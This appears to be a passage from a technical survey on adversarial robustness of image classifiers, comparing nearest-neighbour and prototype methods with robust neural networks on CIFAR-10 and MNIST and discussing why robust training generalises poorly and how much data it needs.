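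Most work on robust networks uses sup-norm attacks with a radius of 8/255, or 0.031. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks at this radius with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzed the 98 CIFAR-10 networks listed there for this radius, dating from 2018 to 2024. The most robust, a very large WideResNet-94-16 with an addition called MeanSparse, has 93.6% accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks first a network by Bartoldson and colleagues with the same basic architecture. The 98 networks average 87.5% accuracy and 53.4% robust accuracy.

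Nobody seems to have measured 1-NN at this radius. The largest radius Voráček and Hein tested was 2/255, where they certified 22.5%. 1-NN would still do worse than the networks, because its robust accuracy cannot exceed its ordinary accuracy of 35.7%. RobustBench also covers Euclidean attacks with a radius of 0.5. 1-NN's robust accuracy there can be at most 25.7%, its value at a radius of 0.25, while the 20 networks on that leaderboard average 76.4%.

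Robustness still reduces these networks' accuracy. The top network at 8/255 is 5.9 points less accurate than the best undefended classifier that Bunzel lists. Part of this difference comes from architecture, since the average loss across the leaderboard fell from 12.0 points to 7.6 when Bunzel compared each robust network with an undefended one of the same or a similar design.

### Neighbors in a learned feature space

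A classifier can search for neighbors using features computed by a network instead of pixel distance. Papernot and McDaniel proposed this as a defense in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018). Their method finds the training examples closest to an input in each layer of a network and, for each possible label, counts how many have a different one. It compares these counts with the counts that held-out examples get for their true labels, then predicts the label that looks most normal by this standard. An input whose neighbors disagree from layer to layer gets a low credibility score. Papernot and McDaniel hoped that an attack on the final layer would leave the neighbors in earlier layers unchanged.

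An attacker can change those neighbors too. In *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2019), Sitawarin and Wagner tested the defense against an early version of their 2020 gradient attack on $k$-NN, which was much more effective than previous attacks.

Voráček and Hein tried a related idea that provides certified robustness. They placed prototypes in the feature space of LPIPS, an image distance that compares the internal activations of a fixed network and agrees with human judgments of similarity better than pixel distance does. On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of the prototype classifier from 49.2% to 80.3%. Its certified robust accuracy for perturbations measured in LPIPS was 40.5%, while a network that other researchers had trained against such perturbations had 9.8% accuracy under attack.

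The advantage disappeared for perturbations measured in pixels. Under sup-norm attacks of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, robust accuracy with the learned features was at most 49%, 23%, 2% and 0%. At 2/255, the pixel-space prototypes had 32.7% (PNPC) and 35.2% (GLVQ). Compared with PNPC, the learned features raised accuracy by 31 points but lowered robust accuracy at this radius by at least 9 points.

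### Why a gap between features does not protect pixels

A network can stretch distances. Two images that differ by a tiny amount in every pixel may end up far apart in feature space, so a wide gap between the classes there is compatible with a very narrow one in pixels. To transfer a guarantee, one needs a limit on the stretching. Suppose a network $\phi$ satisfies

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

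for a given input $x$ and all other inputs $x'$, and a classifier in feature space withstands every perturbation of $\phi(x)$ up to $\varepsilon$. A pixel perturbation of at most $\varepsilon/L$ moves the features by at most $\varepsilon$, so the prediction stays the same. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, use this short argument as the basis of a defense. If the margin in feature space is 5 and $L$ is 100, the guarantee in pixels is 0.05. If nothing limits $L$, there is no guarantee at all.

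Training has to keep the classes apart in feature space while limiting $L$, because a small $L$ is not enough by itself. Dividing all features by 100 divides both $L$ and the margin by 100, so their ratio stays the same.

Khan and colleagues add random noise to each training image and penalize the network if the features move too far. They then fit one GLVQ prototype per class in the resulting feature space. On MNIST, the classifier was about 53% accurate under sup-norm attacks of size 0.2, while the same classifier without the penalty fell to nearly zero. GLVQ with sup-norm distance and prototypes in pixel space does better even at a larger radius, with a certified robust accuracy of 80.8% at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, an attack needed an average Euclidean perturbation of 0.194 both with and without the penalty.

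Random noise is a weak test of stretching in high dimensions. Suppose a network multiplies distances by 10 along one direction and by 0 along all others. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a random perturbation typically has only 1/55 of its length in that direction, and the measured stretch is about 0.18. An attacker who knows the direction gets the full factor of 10. Khan and colleagues accordingly call their robustness empirical. Their CIFAR-10 network exceeded the intended limit for 95% of the noisy pairs they sampled.

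In *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) assume that a network can turn small changes to an input into large changes in its features. In their model, an attacker can move the features any distance, but only within a random low-dimensional subspace. They prove that any classifier that must always give an answer is then vulnerable on at least one class, however well separated the classes are. The starting point hardly matters after a very long move, so two inputs of different classes that move far enough in the same direction usually end up with the same label, which is wrong for one of them.

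A nearest-neighbor rule can avoid this by abstaining when no training example lies within a threshold distance. The attacker then has to bring the features close to a training example of the wrong class. Suppose the threshold is half the distance to that example and the attacker can move only along one random line. The probability that the line passes close enough is 13% in three dimensions and about $10^{-20}$ in 64 dimensions, so even 50,000 such examples give the attacker almost no chance.

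The result gives nearest neighbors a clear advantage over classifiers that cannot abstain, but it is weak evidence about how they perform against pixel attacks. An attacker who follows the gradient can move features directly toward an example of the wrong class instead of in a random direction. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that their model is an abstraction.

### The training results of 2020

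Networks are the better classifiers on CIFAR-10, but they too fall short of what the separation of the images seems to allow. Yang and colleagues looked for the reason by comparing the robust accuracy of networks on training and test images, using a gradient attack with ten steps:

| Training method on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
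| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.7% | 78.8% | 52.3% |

Adversarial training made the network robust on almost all of its training images but on fewer than half of the new ones. This gap was 50 percentage points, compared with 16 for ordinary accuracy. Yang and colleagues concluded that robust training methods generalize poorly and added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting.

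With dropout, the gap between robust training and test accuracy for TRADES shrank from 43 to 26 points, mostly because robust training accuracy fell by 12 points. Robust test accuracy rose by only 4. Dropout did not help adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where robust test accuracy went from 43.5% to 43.1%. It helped more on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where it raised the robust test accuracy of TRADES from 58.1% to 63.2%. Each result comes from a single training run.

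These figures are out of date. The best network on RobustBench is now about 32 points more robust than the adversarially trained network from 2020, even though RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a stronger test. The table is still useful for separating two questions that need different answers: why ordinary training produces networks with no robustness, and why the robustness gained in robust training fails to carry over to new images.

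### Training that prefers fragile solutions

Ordinary training optimizes only for correct labels on the training images. Many different networks achieve that, and the one training produces depends on the algorithm. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) studied clustered data whose cluster centers point in nearly perpendicular directions. They proved that gradient flow, an idealized form of the usual training algorithm, produces two-layer networks that are accurate on new inputs but vulnerable to small Euclidean perturbations, even though robust two-layer networks exist for the same data.

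Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe the mechanism in *Feature Averaging*. Instead of learning each cluster separately, each hidden unit learns an average of the cluster centers. Suppose there are $m$ clusters, half of them positive, and each center lies at distance $R$ from the origin along its own axis. Any two centers are $R\sqrt2$ apart. A network that averages the clusters behaves near the centers like the sum of the coordinates of all positive clusters minus the sum for all negative ones. At a positive center this score is $R$. An attacker who changes all $m$ coordinates a little, each in the harmful direction, lowers the score by $\sqrt m$ per unit of distance. The robustness radii at the centers are therefore

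$$\frac{R}{\sqrt m}\ \text{ for the averaging network},\qquad \frac{R}{\sqrt2}\ \text{ for 1-NN with one example at each center.}$$

With $R=10$ and 100 clusters, these are 1 and 7.1. The data is well separated and both classifiers label every center correctly, but 1-NN treats each cluster individually and so uses the whole gap. Li, Pan and colleagues also proved that if the training labels say which cluster each example belongs to, a network can learn the individual clusters and can then be turned into a classifier with the best possible robustness.

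The tendency toward fragile solutions may help explain the MNIST results, where 1-NN is accurate and the small network with ordinary training is much less robust. It fits CIFAR-10 less well, because 1-NN would be almost perfect on tight, well-separated clusters but is only 35.7% accurate on CIFAR-10. More importantly, it cannot account for the 50-point gap, because adversarial training penalizes fragility directly and succeeded on the training images.

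### Whether the networks are too small

Another explanation, based on the exponential bound on network size in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022), is that current networks may be too small to be robust on new images. If so, more training will not help.

Prach and Lampert tested part of this explanation in 2025. They used Lipschitz networks, which by design never increase Euclidean distances, so the difference between two classes' scores directly gives a certificate of robustness. After 3,000 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, one such network had almost perfect certified robust accuracy on that set, even at a radius of 1, about seven times the usual test radius of 36/255. Its robust accuracy on the test images was much lower at every radius. Yang and colleagues had shown something similar for sup-norm attacks with networks trained on both the training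 and test images.

So the networks are large enough for the images that exist. Prach and Lampert point out that they may still be too small for all the images that could occur, which is the case the 2022 theorem covers. The special architecture is not the obstacle either. Prach and Lampert trained a single Lipschitz design with two versions of a loss function and got either 93.2% accuracy with no certified robustness or 76.8% accuracy with 61.7% certified robust accuracy. No setting achieved both good generalization and robustness.

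Network size does seem to matter once there is more data. When Prach and Lampert trained Lipschitz networks of a fixed size on up to a million computer-generated images, the gains from adding images eventually leveled off. They also cite Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), who studied sup-norm attacks and concluded that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 with current techniques would take far more computation than training the large language models of the time.

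### Whether there is too little data

To measure the effect of data alone, Prach and Lampert trained networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, making more passes over smaller subsets so that every network received the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. More computation on the same data helped much less. Fully connected networks did about as well as convolutional ones, although convolution helps greatly in ordinary image classification.

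At 5 points per doubling of the training data, going from 62% to 95% would take 6.6 doublings, or about 5 million images. The true number is probably higher, because the curve has to flatten as it approaches 100%, and on MNIST it visibly does. The 2024 network that reached 78.1% was trained on a million generated images in addition to the 50,000 real ones. That is 4.4 doublings, so the same rate would predict 84%.

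1-NN benefits far less from extra data than neural networks do. Prach and Lampert estimate that CIFAR-10 has a dimension of about 28, at which doubling the training set brings the nearest neighbor only 2.4% closer. They calculate that it would take $10^{31}$ training images for a typical test image to have a neighbor at a distance of about 1. By the same formula, the distance with the existing training set is nearly 9, about three times the distance of 2.83 between the closest training images of different classes.

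One of their explanations for the steady gain nevertheless treats the network like a neighbor-based method. Suppose the prediction for each test image depends on only a few training images, such as its nearest neighbors. When the $n$-th training image is added, the chance that it is one of them is proportional to $1/n$. These chances add up to roughly a logarithm, so each doubling of the sample adds roughly the same number of useful images. To support this explanation, they found that Lipschitz networks do better on test images that have a training image close by, at least when closeness is measured by angle.

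### Directions with little variance

More data would be especially important if real images resembled the hypercube construction, with its tiny feature that only non-robust classifiers can use. Prach and Lampert looked for such features by sorting the 3,072 principal components of CIFAR-10 by how much the images vary along them. They then trained an ordinary network and a Lipschitz network on selected components:

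| Components kept | Share of variance | Accuracy, ordinary network | Certified robust accuracy, Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| 1 to 512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 1 to 16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 513 to 3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1 to 16 and 513 to 3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

The last 2,560 components contain only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network can correctly classify 85% of test images from them. A robust network does no better than guessing with them, because a small perturbation is enough to overwrite them. A Lipschitz network trained without data augmentation reached a certified robust accuracy of 97% on the training images using only the first 16 components, but these components do not generalize well.

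CIFAR-10 thus shares some features with the hypercube, as Prach and Lampert conclude. But in the table, removing the last 2,560 components, which have low variance, lowers the ordinary network's score by only 3 points and the Lipschitz network's by 1, and about 30 points still separate them. Most of the difference must come from how the two networks use the first 512 components. Some of those also have low variance, so the same mechanism may operate within them, but the experiment does not test this.

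### Generated images in 2026

The most recent results still suggest that data is a major limit. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks with zero to 50 million extra images generated by diffusion models, and found that adding more images remained important for robustness. The paper also used the diffusion model's internal features as an extra training signal. For a mid-sized network, this raised accuracy from 92.4% to 93.2% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 67.3% to 67.9%.

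Gains from generated images do not prove that the original dataset contains too little information. A generator trained only on the 50,000 training images cannot add new facts about cats or trucks, so any improvement from its output means that the classifier's training had not extracted something the original images already contained. Some projects do add outside information. The network with 78.1% certified robust accuracy used generated images filtered by a model trained on 940 million images. The effects of scarce data and weak training methods are therefore hard to separate. A method that made better use of each image would need fewer of them, and nearest neighbors in pixel space are the extreme case of a method that needs too many.
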